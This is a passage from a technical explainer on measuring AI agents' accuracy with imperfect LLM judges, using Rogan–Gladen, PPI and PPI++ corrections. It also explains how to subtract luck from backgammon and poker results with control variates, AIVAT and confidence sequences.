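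PPI++ estimate = labelled accuracy + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled − pass rate on labelled decisions)

With λ = 0 the evaluator ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 the formula is plain PPI. The variance is smallest when

λ = A(1 − A) × J / [(1 + m/n) × p(1 − p)]

where m is the number of labelled decisions and n the number of unlabelled ones. For the judge in the example, with an agent that is right 90% of the time, λ is 0.37. The estimate is then 88% + 0.37 × 2 points, or 88.7%.

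The methods differ a great deal in precision. The following intervals are for that agent and judge, with 200 random labels and 1,000 unlabelled decisions:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.070 |
| PPI | ±0.051 |
| The 200 labels alone | ±0.042 |
| PPI++ | ±0.036 |

Here the evaluator would get a better estimate from the labels alone than from Rogan–Gladen or plain PPI. Rogan–Gladen does worst because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, even though the share of good decisions among the labeled ones is itself an estimate of the agent's accuracy.

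Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that if the labelled decisions are a random sample, PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also prove that for pass-or-fail labels, PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance that any such method can achieve without further assumptions. The best use of a verdict is to replace it with the average label of the decisions that got it, and a single λ is enough to do this when there are only two verdicts. For ratings with more levels, a more flexible method can sometimes do better.

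The evaluator has to estimate λ from the same labels, which adds a small bias in small samples. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested similar corrections on the coefficients of statistical models and used at least 200 expert labels, because the methods became unstable with fewer. A single average has fewer unknowns, so 200 is a cautious guide rather than a firm minimum.

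Rogan–Gladen can give a better estimate than the labels alone if the judge is good enough. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and unlimited verdicts, both rates have to be at least about 85%. At 90%, the method gives a better estimate only for agents whose true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

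### Using labels from elsewhere

An important advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the calibration set can have a different share of good decisions from the agent's own work, because the method requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity be the same in both. PPI requires the judge's average error to be the same in both, and that average changes with the share of good decisions even when sensitivity and specificity don't.

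The calibration set in the first example was half good and half bad, and the judge passes (90 + 20)/200 = 55% of it, 5 points above the true rate. PPI would subtract those 5 points from the agent's 83% and report 78%, but the agent's true accuracy is 90%. The judge was too harsh on this agent because the agent makes few mistakes that the judge could wrongly pass. Using the labels alone would give 50%, which is even further off.

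Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, which is why they prefer Rogan–Gladen despite its larger variance. Their recommendation doesn't conflict with that of Chen and colleagues, because the two groups assume different calibration sets. An evaluator who has labels for a random sample of the agent's own decisions should use PPI++. If the labels come from constructed cases, an older test or another agent, the evaluator has to use Rogan–Gladen and needs a reason to believe that the judge's error rates carry over to the agent's decisions.

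### Youden's J as a warning sign

The Rogan–Gladen estimate divides by J, so its variance grows as 1/J². A 2-point error in the pass rate becomes a 3-point error in the corrected accuracy at J = 0.7, a 7-point error at J = 0.3 and a 20-point error at J = 0.1. The corrected accuracy can also fall below 0% or above 100%. With the judge in the example, a pass rate of 93% would give 104%.

PPI++ handles a poor judge better. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate comes to depend on the labels alone. The judge then does not reduce the number of labels needed, but it adds little error to the estimate.

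Agreement with trusted labels is a poor substitute for J, because a judge can agree on 90% of cases and still miss every bad one, as in the earlier clinical notes example. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals (J + 1)/2 and so ranks judges in the same order as J.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a small bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with agreement r can put an agent's score off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. With 90% agreement on each of two agents, one score could be 10 points too high and the other 10 points too low, so the judge could rank the agents wrongly even if their true accuracies were almost 20 points apart. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so agreement alone would have to exceed 99% to guarantee their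 order.

### One calibration set for two agents

An evaluator who compares a new agent with an old one may already have trusted labels for the old one. Reusing them with Rogan–Gladen saves the cost of labelling the new agent's decisions. The specificity terms then cancel, and the corrected difference is simply

difference in accuracy = difference in pass rates / J

Dividing by a positive J can't change the sign of a number. If the judge scores the worse agent higher, this correction will make the error larger.

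Fiedler found such a case in MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The judge, Mistral Large, read two models' reasoning on biology questions, with the final answers removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the trusted labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and scored the models on the rest.

| Estimate | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference in points (95% interval) |
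|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge's pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

(The estimates are medians over many random resamples, so the differences don't always match the columns exactly.)

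The judge recognised 98.8% of Qwen's good answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its specificity was low for both, at 39.5% and 34.8%. The error from using agent B's calibration for agent A is

error in A's accuracy = [A × (SeA − SeB) − (1 − A) × (SpA − SpB)] / JB

where A is the first agent's true accuracy and the letters after Se, Sp and J show which agent the rate belongs to. For Gemma, this gives [0.766 × (−0.242) − 0.234 × (−0.047)] / 0.382, or about −46 points. The actual estimate was 52 points too low. A larger calibration set would not have helped, because the evaluator would only have measured the wrong agent's rates more precisely.

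Using separate labels removed the false certainty, but the Rogan–Gladen interval was too wide to be useful because J for Gemma was only 0.09. PPI++ estimated the correct sign for the difference, but its interval excluded the true value. An unrepresentative calibration set may be the reason, since PPI++ depends mostly on the labelled questions when the judge is this poor, and Fiedler used a single random split.

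Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each agent and checking whether the difference could be zero. In biology there was a clear difference, with J 0.289 lower for Gemma (95% interval 0.125 to 0.456). But the check can miss a problem. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval 3.0 to 15.6). Two nearly tied agents therefore need separate labels even if the check finds no difference. The check also requires labels for both agents, which uses up much of the saving.

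### A judge that reports no defects

No formula can correct a score that never varies. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automatic gate that decides whether a conversation passes reported no failures in a batch of 100 test conversations, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

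When the pass rate is 100%, the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes specificity / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This is never below 1, so the agent still appears to have made no mistakes after the correction. If the gate really passes everything, its specificity and the denominator, J, are both zero, and the formula gives 0/0.

This happened partly because the gate could fail a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. It ignored the language model's quality ratings. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed all of them. An evaluator who gets a perfect score should therefore check that a bad decision can fail, for example by inserting a few known mistakes.

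If the gate does reject some decisions, the correction depends heavily on how often it rejects good ones. Suppose it rejects 10% of all decisions and catches 20% of the bad ones. The true failure rate is 50% if it never rejects a good decision, but 33% if it rejects 5% of good decisions. Zhang and colleagues had not measured how often the gate rejects good decisions, so they present their own calculations of this kind only as illustrations.

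### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

An evaluator who does not know a judge's exact error rates may still have good reason to think they lie within certain limits. In the 830-of-1,000 example, suppose sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and specificity is between 0.7 and 0.9. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives an accuracy between 0.82 and 0.97, before allowing for sampling error in the pass rate.

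*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) builds such limits into the estimate. Its method finds the combination of agent accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that makes all the observed verdicts and labels most probable, considering only error rates within the bounds. This keeps a small calibration set from producing implausible estimates of those rates.

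The bounds could come from outside knowledge, but in their experiments Shen and colleagues calculate them from the same trusted labels, so the method still needs those labels. They use 75% credible intervals, ranges that have a 75% probability of containing the true rate, given the labels and a neutral starting assumption. If a judge passes 90 of 100 good decisions, the range for its sensitivity is about 0.86 to 0.93.

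Narrow bounds reduce the variance but introduce a bias if the true rate lies outside them. If the bounds are fixed, collecting more data does not remove this bias. Errors in the bounds on sensitivity have the largest effect when most decisions are good, for the same reason that sensitivity accounted for most of the variance in the example.

On data about toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced the mean squared error (the variance plus the squared bias) by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. A version that treats groups of decisions separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. Shen and colleagues' theory covers only fixed values for the judge's rates, not bounds calculated from the same labels, so an evaluator should test the method on simulated data before relying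 on it.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the agent it scores, no unbiased correction method can reduce the number of trusted labels required by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the verdicts and the trusted labels. With m labels and unlimited verdicts, the best unbiased estimate has

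variance = [A(1 − A) / m] × (1 − ρ²)

An estimate from the labels alone has a variance of A(1 − A)/m, so adding the judge's verdicts makes m labels as useful as m/(1 − ρ²) labels at most. In the running example ρ² is 0.31, so 200 labels are as useful as about 291 at most, and about 270 with 1,000 verdicts. ρ² would have to reach 0.5 to make the labels twice as useful.

The judge's rejections explain why it can't exceed that. A judge that passed everything would be right exactly as often as the agent. If the actual judge is no more accurate than this, its correct rejections can't outnumber its wrong ones, so at most half of the decisions it rejects are really bad. The most informative judge of this kind rejects every bad decision along with an equal number of good ones. For an agent with accuracy A, working out the correlation for such a judge gives

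largest possible value of ρ² = (A − ½) / A

and the labels become worth at most 2A times as many. This is 1.8 times for an agent that is right 90% of the time, and it approaches 2 only as the agent approaches perfection.

The theorem requires that the trusted labels be a random sample of the agent's own decisions, and that both labels and verdicts be pass or fail. A slightly weaker version holds for judges that give a numerical score. The calculation above also assumes that J is positive, because a judge that was always wrong would be perfectly informative once the evaluator reversed its verdicts.

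The judge's accuracy here is how often its verdicts are right, which can differ from how often it would answer the questions correctly itself. If a judge marks an answer wrong whenever it differs from the judge's own answer, the verdict is still right when the agent and the judge choose different wrong options. A judge can therefore grade better than it answers on questions with many wrong options, and the limit may not apply.

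Savings in practice tend to be smaller. In experiments on two language-model benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues saw savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit that compared judges' scores with labels from workers, found that the scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the labels. Even the best linear correction could therefore narrow the interval by no more than about 4%, the same as adding 9% more labels. Correction removed almost all of the bias, but it gave wider intervals than the labels alone at every number of labels tested.

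An evaluator can save more labels by reusing those from earlier agents, a case the theorem doesn't cover. But this requires the judge's error rates to be the same for the new agent, and that assumption failed in the biology example. The limit is most restrictive for new agents that may be better than any available judge. When a strong judge scores a weak agent, correction can still save a large share of the labels.

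### When the trusted labels are wrong

All these methods treat the trusted labels as correct. Lee and colleagues define true accuracy as the share of answers that people would judge correct, and assume that those people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. If the labellers make mistakes, a correction based on a random sample of the agent's decisions estimates the score the agent would get if the same labellers judged all of its decisions.

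Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, and the labellers recognise 95% of good decisions and 95% of bad ones. The labellers would pass 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86% of its decisions. As the number of labels grows, the PPI++ estimate will therefore approach 86%, and its interval will narrow around it. An evaluator who knows the labellers' error rates can recover the 90% by applying the Rogan–Gladen formula a second time: (0.86 + 0.95 − 1)/0.90 = 90%. Those rates are hard to estimate from agreement between experts alone, as the section on panels explained.

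Wrong labels also undermine Rogan–Gladen's main advantage. Suppose these labellers check a calibration set in which half the decisions are good, and their mistakes are independent of the judge's. A judge with a true sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.8 will appear to have 0.865 and 0.765. If the judge passes 83% of the decisions being scored, the corrected accuracy is 94%, compared with a true accuracy of 90% and the 86% these labellers would give. Rates measured against imperfect labels depend on the share of good decisions in the calibration set, so the evaluator can't safely apply them to another set.

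Even careful annotators miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators read the same 80 conversations independently. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. They disagreed on 8 conversations, and in 7 of those one annotator had missed a real defect. Correcting the score with the first annotator's labels would move it toward a defect rate of 19%, while using the second's would move it toward 11%.

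The problem is harder to notice when a model supplies the labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges of code quality on 54 cases. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those 15 labelled the other 39. As the paper acknowledges, its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model. The agents and judges in the study also came from a single model family. When a judge and the model that labels its calibration set make the same mistakes, those mistakes are counted as correct verdicts, and the correction leaves them in the score.

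## Subtracting luck from observed outcomes

The corrections in the previous section need trusted labels. In games of chance, the final result can replace those labels because nobody has to judge who won. An agent's average result over many games is an unbiased measure of how well it plays against its opponents, but luck makes results so noisy that an evaluator may need hundreds of thousands of games. A reference can reduce that number if the evaluator uses it only to estimate how lucky each player was, and subtracts the estimate from the result. If done correctly, this keeps the score unbiased even when the reference is a poor player.

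### Results as luck plus skill

Zare (2000), a mathematician who writes about backgammon, starts from an identity that holds for any game of luck and skill:

final result − starting value = net luck + net skill

The starting value is the average result from the first position under perfect play. Net luck is the total amount by which the dice changed the player's prospects. Net skill is the opponent's total true loss minus the player's own. In a game that starts out even, the starting value is zero, so

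net skill = final result − net luck

An evaluator could estimate luck by using a backgammon program to value the position before each roll and again after the best move for that roll, and treating the difference as luck. The program Snowie does this. But over a whole game, the changes in the program's values add up to the final result, and each change comes from either a roll or a move. Subtracting the changes from rolls leaves the changes from moves, which are the players' apparent losses. This method therefore gives the same score as using the program to score the moves directly, with the same errors.

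These include the bias toward players that resemble the reference. GNU Backgammon's *Overall rating*, a page in another program's manual, gives an example. The program can play without looking ahead (0-ply) or by looking two turns ahead (2-ply), which is stronger. If a 0-ply analysis scores a game between the two versions, it makes 0-ply the favourite. The manual recommends the luck-adjusted result as an unbiased measure. (It describes this as the result *plus* the luck, but under Zare's identity the luck has to be subtracted.)

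To fix this, Zare compares the value after a roll with the average value over all possible rolls. Suppose a program values a position at 0.2 before the roll, but values the resulting position at +1 for half of the rolls and −1 for the other half. Subtracting 0.2 from the value after the roll gives luck of +0.8 or −1.2, which averages −0.2 and would bias the score. Subtracting the average over all rolls, which is zero, gives luck of +1 or −1, which averages zero.

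The values after each roll should all assume that the move is chosen in the same way, such as by taking the program's preferred move. If the evaluator used the agent's actual move for the roll that occurred, the agent's mistakes would count as bad luck.

### Why a poor luck estimate adds no bias

*Variance Reduction* (Montgomery, 2000) uses a small endgame to show why the reference's errors do not bias the luck-adjusted average. Blue wins immediately by rolling a double, which happens one time in six. Otherwise White rolls and wins three times in four. Blue's true winning chance is therefore 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/4 = 37.5%.

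An exact luck estimate gives Blue +62.5 points for a double and −12.5 for any other roll. If White then rolls, it gives Blue +75 if White fails and −25 if White succeeds. Montgomery also tries rough guesses of +50, −10, +45 and −15 for these four outcomes, and the exact values with their signs reversed.

| Luck estimate | Blue rolls a double | White fails | White wins | Average score | Standard deviation |
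|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 | 37.5 | 48.4 |
| Exact | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Rough | 50 | 65 | 25 | 37.5 | 16.8 |
| Backwards | 162.5 | 162.5 | −37.5 | 37.5 | 96.8 |

All four averages are correct because each luck estimate averages zero over the possible rolls. With the rough guesses, for example, the estimate for Blue's first roll averages 1/6 × 50 − 5/6 × 10 = 0. Subtracting a quantity that averages zero can change the spread of the scores but not their average.

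The quality of the reference therefore affects precision. With the exact values, a single game gives the right answer. With the rough values, one adjusted game is as precise as about eight unadjusted games. With the backwards values, it takes four adjusted games to match one unadjusted game. Montgomery puts the typical gain in backgammon at a factor of about 25.

A reference can be so bad that adjusting for luck increases the standard deviation of the results, though this is rare. In a letter exchange, Jacobs and Montgomery discuss a position called the Kauder paradox, where adjusting with the program Jellyfish 2.0 increased the standard deviation slightly. An evaluator can detect this problem by comparing the standard deviations of the adjusted and unadjusted results.

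Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a control variate. The general formula is

adjusted result = result − c × (luck estimate − its known average)

where c is a constant. The variance is smallest when c is the covariance of the result and the luck estimate divided by the variance of the luck estimate. It is then (1 − ρ²) times the original variance, where ρ is the correlation between the two. Cutting the standard deviation to a third requires a correlation of 0.94. The backwards estimate has a correlation of −1, so with c = −1 it would remove all the luck. The weight λ in PPI++ plays the same role as c.

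### Jellyfish against Snowie

Zare tried the method on a one-point match between Jellyfish 3 and Snowie 3, with luck estimates from Snowie's fastest setting. On his scale, a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, so 0.02 corresponds to one percentage point of winning chance. Jellyfish won:

estimated net skill = final result − estimated luck = 1 − 0.865 = +0.135

This makes Jellyfish stronger by 6.8 percentage points. Snowie's direct analysis, on its strongest setting, instead favoured Snowie by 0.8 points. It found that Jellyfish had lost 0.98 points through mistakes and Snowie 0.17.

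Zare admits that the unbiased figure is probably further from the truth than the biased one. The luck estimate removed most but not all of the luck, and the remainder can't average out over a single match.

The details of the match suggest an even larger error. The article lists Snowie's average value before each roll, its value after the roll, and the difference between them as luck. Two of the differences have the wrong sign, and the luck column does not add up to 0.865. Recalculating the luck from the listed values gives a total of +0.709 and an estimated skill of +0.291, which would make Jellyfish stronger by nearly 15 points.

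### When to prefer the biased score

The error of a direct analysis has a part that more games don't reduce, while the error of the luck-adjusted result shrinks toward zero. Let b be the bias of the direct analysis, t its standard deviation per game, and s the standard deviation of the luck-adjusted result per game. After n independent games, the mean squared errors are

direct analysis: b² + t²/n

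luck-adjusted result: s²/n

The luck-adjusted result is better once n exceeds (s² − t²)/b².

Between equal players, the unadjusted result of a one-point match has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. Suppose subtracting luck reduces this to 10, and the direct analysis has a standard deviation of 2. If the direct analysis has a bias of 1 point, the luck-adjusted result becomes the better estimate after 96 matches. With a bias of 3 points it takes 11 matches, and with a bias of 0.2 points it takes 2,400.

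The direct analysis is therefore preferable when there are few games and the reference plays much better than both agents. The luck-adjusted result is preferable when there are many games, when an agent may be as good as the reference, or when the games lead to positions that the reference misjudges.

Even an imperfect luck adjustment can make a moderate number of games informative. Zare imagines 25 matches against a program that wins 60% of the time. The program should win 15, but it has a 15% chance of winning 12 or fewer and a 15% chance of winning 18 or more. He then assumes that the skill difference shown varies by 10 points from match to match, and that the luck estimate for each match is off by 10 points. The adjusted score would then correspond to between 14 and 16 wins 88% of the time. Without the adjustment, the same precision would require more than ten times as many matches.

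Unlike the direct analysis, the luck-adjusted result gives only a total and doesn't show which moves were mistakes. It also measures the agent relative to its opponent, so two equally bad players will both average zero.

### Rollouts

The same identity can be used to estimate the value of a position. In a rollout, a program plays both sides from that position many times and averages the results. If the program's mistakes cost both sides equally, net skill is zero, and

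starting value = final result − net luck

Zare (2002), in *Rollouts*, rolled out one position five times, using 36 games each time. Estimates of the average points won per game ranged from 0.446 to 0.595, with 95% intervals from ±0.062 to ±0.103. A rollout of 1,440 games gave 0.532 ± 0.013.

To choose between two moves, an evaluator rolls out both and compares the averages. If the rollouts are independent and their standard errors are a and b, the standard error of the difference is √(a² + b²). Jacobs rolled out two opening moves and got −0.014 with a standard error of 0.011, and +0.007 with a standard error of 0.010. He thought the gap of 0.021 was two standard errors. Montgomery pointed out that the standard error of the gap is about 0.015, so the gap is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

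Several techniques make rollouts faster:

- Subtracting luck reduces the number of games needed by a factor of ten or more, according to Zare, or perhaps three if the program understands the position poorly.
- Stratification makes each of the 36 possible first rolls occur equally often, which removes the luck of that roll.
- Truncation stops each game after a few moves and uses the program's value of the position reached. This can cut the time needed by a factor of up to 50, but errors in those values then bias the result.

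GNU Backgammon's developers point out that truncating rollouts is safer for comparing two moves than for estimating the value of one position. The rollouts for the two moves tend to reach similar positions, so subtracting one average from the other cancels part of the error.

None of these techniques corrects the program's mistakes during the games. As the number of games grows, a rollout converges on the value the position would have if both players played like the program. That value can differ from the true value when one side's decisions are harder than the other's.

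Zare tested this on a position where one player has nearly all the difficult decisions. Four rollouts with Snowie searching three plies deep valued it at 0.525 to 0.542 for that player, and searching two plies deep gave 0.496 to 0.509. Jellyfish gave 0.464 ± 0.004 over 9,000 games. Only that player is likely to make mistakes, so any program should underestimate the position's value for them. The lowest figure is therefore probably the least accurate, even though it has the narrowest interval.

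In another position, exact solutions showed that Snowie's rollout recommended the wrong decision. Backgammon players can offer to double the stakes, and the opponent must accept or lose the game at the current stakes.

| Choice | Exact value | Snowie's rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Double now | 0.815 | 0.812 ± 0.002 |
| Wait | 0.775 | 0.827 ± 0.003 |

Doubling is correct, but the rollout favoured waiting. Snowie, playing the opponent's side, would wrongly accept a double on the next turn, which made waiting look more profitable than it was. A rollout can improve on a program's immediate judgement, but an evaluator should not automatically trust its result as a label.

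### AIVAT

Poker adds two difficulties. Players can't see each other's cards, and good players choose some actions at random so opponents can't predict them. The results are extremely noisy. In 2015, the program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Professionals consider that margin huge, but even after 80,000 hands it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

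Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, introduced a method that removes several kinds of luck at once. The evaluator needs the full record of each hand, with both players' cards, and the strategy of at least one player. Here a strategy means the probability of each action with every hand the player might hold. The evaluator also needs a value function, which estimates how good each situation is for the agent. If the agent's strategy is the known one, AIVAT works as follows:

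1. Each time the dealer reveals a card, the evaluator calculates the average value over all the cards that could have come and subtracts the value after the actual card. This is the chance correction.
2. Each time the agent acts, the evaluator does the same for the actions it could have chosen, weighted by their known probabilities.
3. At the end, the evaluator replaces the result of the hand with an average over all the private cards that the agent could have held. The opponent's cards and all the bets stay as they were.
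4. The AIVAT score is this average plus all the corrections.

Suppose the agent bets 70% of the time in some situation and checks 30% of the time, and the value function rates the situation at +3 chips after a bet and −2 after a check. The average rating is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5. If the agent bets, the correction is 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, and if it checks, the correction is 1.5 − (−2) = +3.5. The corrections average 0.7 × (−1.5) + 0.3 × 3.5 = 0.

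For the third step, suppose the agent won 10 chips with a strong hand. Given how it played, it had a 25% chance of holding this hand and a 75% chance of holding a weak one that would have lost 10 chips. The evaluator records the weighted average, −5 chips. The opponent couldn't see the agent's cards, so the probability of the opponent's actions was the same in both cases and cancels from the calculation, which means the evaluator doesn't have to know the opponent's strategy.

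The proof that AIVAT is unbiased extends the calculation for the bet. If option a has probability p(a) and estimated value u(a), the average correction is

Σ p(a) × [Σ p(b) u(b) − u(a)] = Σ p(b) u(b) − Σ p(a) u(a) = 0

where each sum runs over all the options. This holds for any values of u, right or wrong. It also holds at every point in the hand, whatever happened earlier, so the corrections together average zero. In the full method, each correction also averages over the agent's possible cards, and Burch and colleagues prove that it still averages zero. The agent therefore cannot improve its expected score by playing in a way that suits the value function.

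Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a simple program played against itself:

| Score | Standard deviation per hand (chips) | Hands needed, relative to the raw result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 25.96 | 100% |
| With chance corrections | 21.29 | 67% |
| With chance corrections and averaging over hidden cards | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

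AIVAT cut the standard deviation to less than a third of its original value, so only about a tenth as many hands were needed. A 95% interval of ±5 big blinds per 100 hands takes about 25,000 hands instead of 259,000. The reduction was almost the same against a much stronger opponent.

AIVAT reduces noise more when its value function fits the players well. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker, Burch and colleagues could calculate nearly perfect values for a program playing itself, and AIVAT removed more than 99.8% of the standard deviation. When the opponent called or raised at random, the same values fitted poorly, and AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by less, from 5.76 to 1.44 chips. Adding corrections for the opponent's actions raised it to 1.78, so using more information can make the score noisier when the values are wrong.

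### Language models playing poker

A language model usually can't give the probability that it would take each action with each possible hand. AIVAT still works if the evaluator knows the opponent's strategy. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a strong poker program whose action probabilities the researchers knew. They could therefore correct for luck in the cards and the program's actions, and average over the program's possible hidden cards.

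GPT-5.4 won 29.05 big blinds per 100 hands, so it appeared to be beating the program easily. Averaging over the program's possible cards reduced this to 5.52. The model's luck with the cards was worth 9.59, and its luck with the program's random choices another 13.77:

5.52 − 9.59 − 13.77 = −17.84

With a standard error of 3.71, the 95% interval runs from −25.1 to −10.6, so GPT-5.4 was clearly the weaker player. Claude Opus 4.6 also finished with a profit (20.94), but its adjusted score was −20.35. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's typical win rate at about +5.

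The hands for GPT-5.4 cost $1,915. If AIVAT cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of ten, as Provost and colleagues state, reaching the same precision without it would have cost about $19,000.

The detailed results in the paper's appendix are better for comparing the models. In the main results, the number after the ± sign is one standard error for GPT-5.4 but nearly two for Claude Opus 4.6, which makes Claude's score look less certain relative to GPT-5.4's than it is.

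An unbiased score is also unbiased only as an estimate of how much a model would win or lose against this particular opponent. GTO Wizard AI plays close to an equilibrium strategy and doesn't adapt to its opponents. Provost and colleagues illustrate this limitation with rock-paper-scissors. A player who always chooses rock will break even on average against an opponent who picks each option a third of the time, but would lose every time to an observant opponent. The benchmark therefore detects actions that lose money against GTO Wizard AI, but not predictable play that a different opponent could exploit.

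### Choosing the value function after seeing the data

The proof for AIVAT allows any value function, but it assumes that the function doesn't depend on the cards that came up. Suppose an evaluator wants to raise an agent's score after a coin has landed heads. Valuing heads at −10 and tails at +10 makes the agent look unlucky by 10, and subtracting this luck adds 10 to its score. If the coin had landed tails, the evaluator could have swapped the two values. Either value function would give an average correction of zero if it were fixed before the flip, but choosing between them afterwards adds 10 every time.

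Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation in the AIVAT*, showed how much luck can be subtracted from observed outcomes, using 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus had played against human professionals. They made only the chance corrections because they did not have Pluribus's action probabilities.

When they first chose the value function that made the adjusted results vary as little as possible, all 14 players appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand. This is impossible in a game where one player's gains are another's losses. The criterion is tempting because less variation normally means more precision. Next, they chose value functions to make each player's result as significant as possible in either direction. Every player appeared to be winning under one function and losing under another, both with overwhelming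 statistical significance.

Kim and Sandholm did not dispute the original Pluribus results and knew of no published evaluation that had made this mistake. They recommend finalizing the value function before looking at the evaluation data. An evaluator can show they did this by publishing the function, or a dated record of it, before the first game.

They also proposed giving less weight to hands whose values are uncertain. This reduced the standard error of Pluribus's win rate from 99 to 75 thousandths of a big blind per hand, equivalent to needing 43% fewer hands. The 99 comes from their own unweighted version, which was noisier than the raw results because they had trained its value function on little data. The raw results had a standard error of 88, so the weighted version needs about 27% fewer hands than using no correction. The original evaluation, which used Pluribus's action probabilities,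 had reached a standard error of 25.

Weighting can also bring back bias. If the uncertain hands tend to have large bets, and the agent tends to lose these hands, giving them less weight makes the agent look better. Kim and Sandholm estimated this bias at only 3 thousandths of a big blind in their data.

### Stopping as soon as the result is clear

Variance reduction shortens an evaluation, but the evaluator still has to decide when to stop. Checking an ordinary 95% interval after every game and stopping when it first excludes zero is invalid because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated 2,000 evaluations in which the agent's true advantage was zero. They checked the interval after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th, and 61% of the evaluations ended with a false claim of a difference.

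A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each game, built so that there is at least a 95% probability that *all* of them contain the true value. The evaluator can then check the results as often as they like and stop at any time, although each interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval.

AV-AIVAT calculates a confidence sequence from AIVAT scores. It also lets the value function improve during the evaluation, provided the function used for each hand was trained only on earlier hands, so that the corrections still average zero. In simulated games of Leduc hold'em, the interval narrowed to ±0.1 chips after a median of 2,280 hands with a function trained this way, compared with 3,078 with a fixed one.

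The paper's title describes evaluation as 74 times cheaper because the raw results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as the AIVAT scores to narrow the interval to the target width. Li and colleagues calculated this from 71,439 hands played by 15 configurations of language-model agents. AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54.

Both sides of this comparison used the same stopping rule, so the ratio measures the saving from AIVAT, not from early stopping. The target was very coarse, at ±1 big blind per hand, or ±100 per 100 hands. Intervals that wide would overlap for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 Mini, whose adjusted scores in the GTO Wizard Benchmark were −16 and −108. There is no measured ratio at half the target width because none of the raw runs was long enough to reach it.

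The 74-fold figure also relies on an approximate confidence sequence, whose guarantee holds only as the number of hands grows. With AIVAT scores, the median run reached ±0.5 big blinds after about 57 hands, and must have reached ±1 sooner. The approximation is weakest with so few hands. When Li and colleagues tested its error rate on resampled data, the sequence for AIVAT scores excluded the true value 12.4% of the time instead of the intended 5%, so part of the speed comes from intervals that are too narrow.

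They also tried a sequence whose guarantee is exact for any number of hands. With this one, the saving fell from 74-fold to 1.37-fold. It requires a limit B on how much a score can differ from zero in a single hand, and its half-width after t hands at the 95% level can never be less than

4 × B × ln(40) / t

Each player starts a hand with 200 big blinds, so B = 200 for the raw results. However small the variance, narrowing the interval to ±1 big blind per hand takes at least 2,951 hands, and narrowing it to ±0.05, or ±5 per 100 hands, takes at least 59,000. Even the 1.37-fold saving has no exact guarantee, because AIVAT's corrections can push a score beyond 200 big blinds, and Li and colleagues have not proved a limit on those corrections in this game.

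The 54-fold reduction in variance is more useful for planning, because it applies to an evaluation of fixed length and doesn't depend on the stopping rule. Early stopping can still be useful at finer scales. In the simulations, the approximate sequence detected an advantage of 20 big blinds per 100 hands every time, after a median of 173 hands, and an advantage of 10 big blinds in 81% of cases. But when there was no advantage, it still reported an advantage in 10.4% of evaluations. An evaluator who relies on it should first measure its error rate on simulated data, and use a stricter level if that rate is too high.

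### Unknown probabilities and missing outcomes

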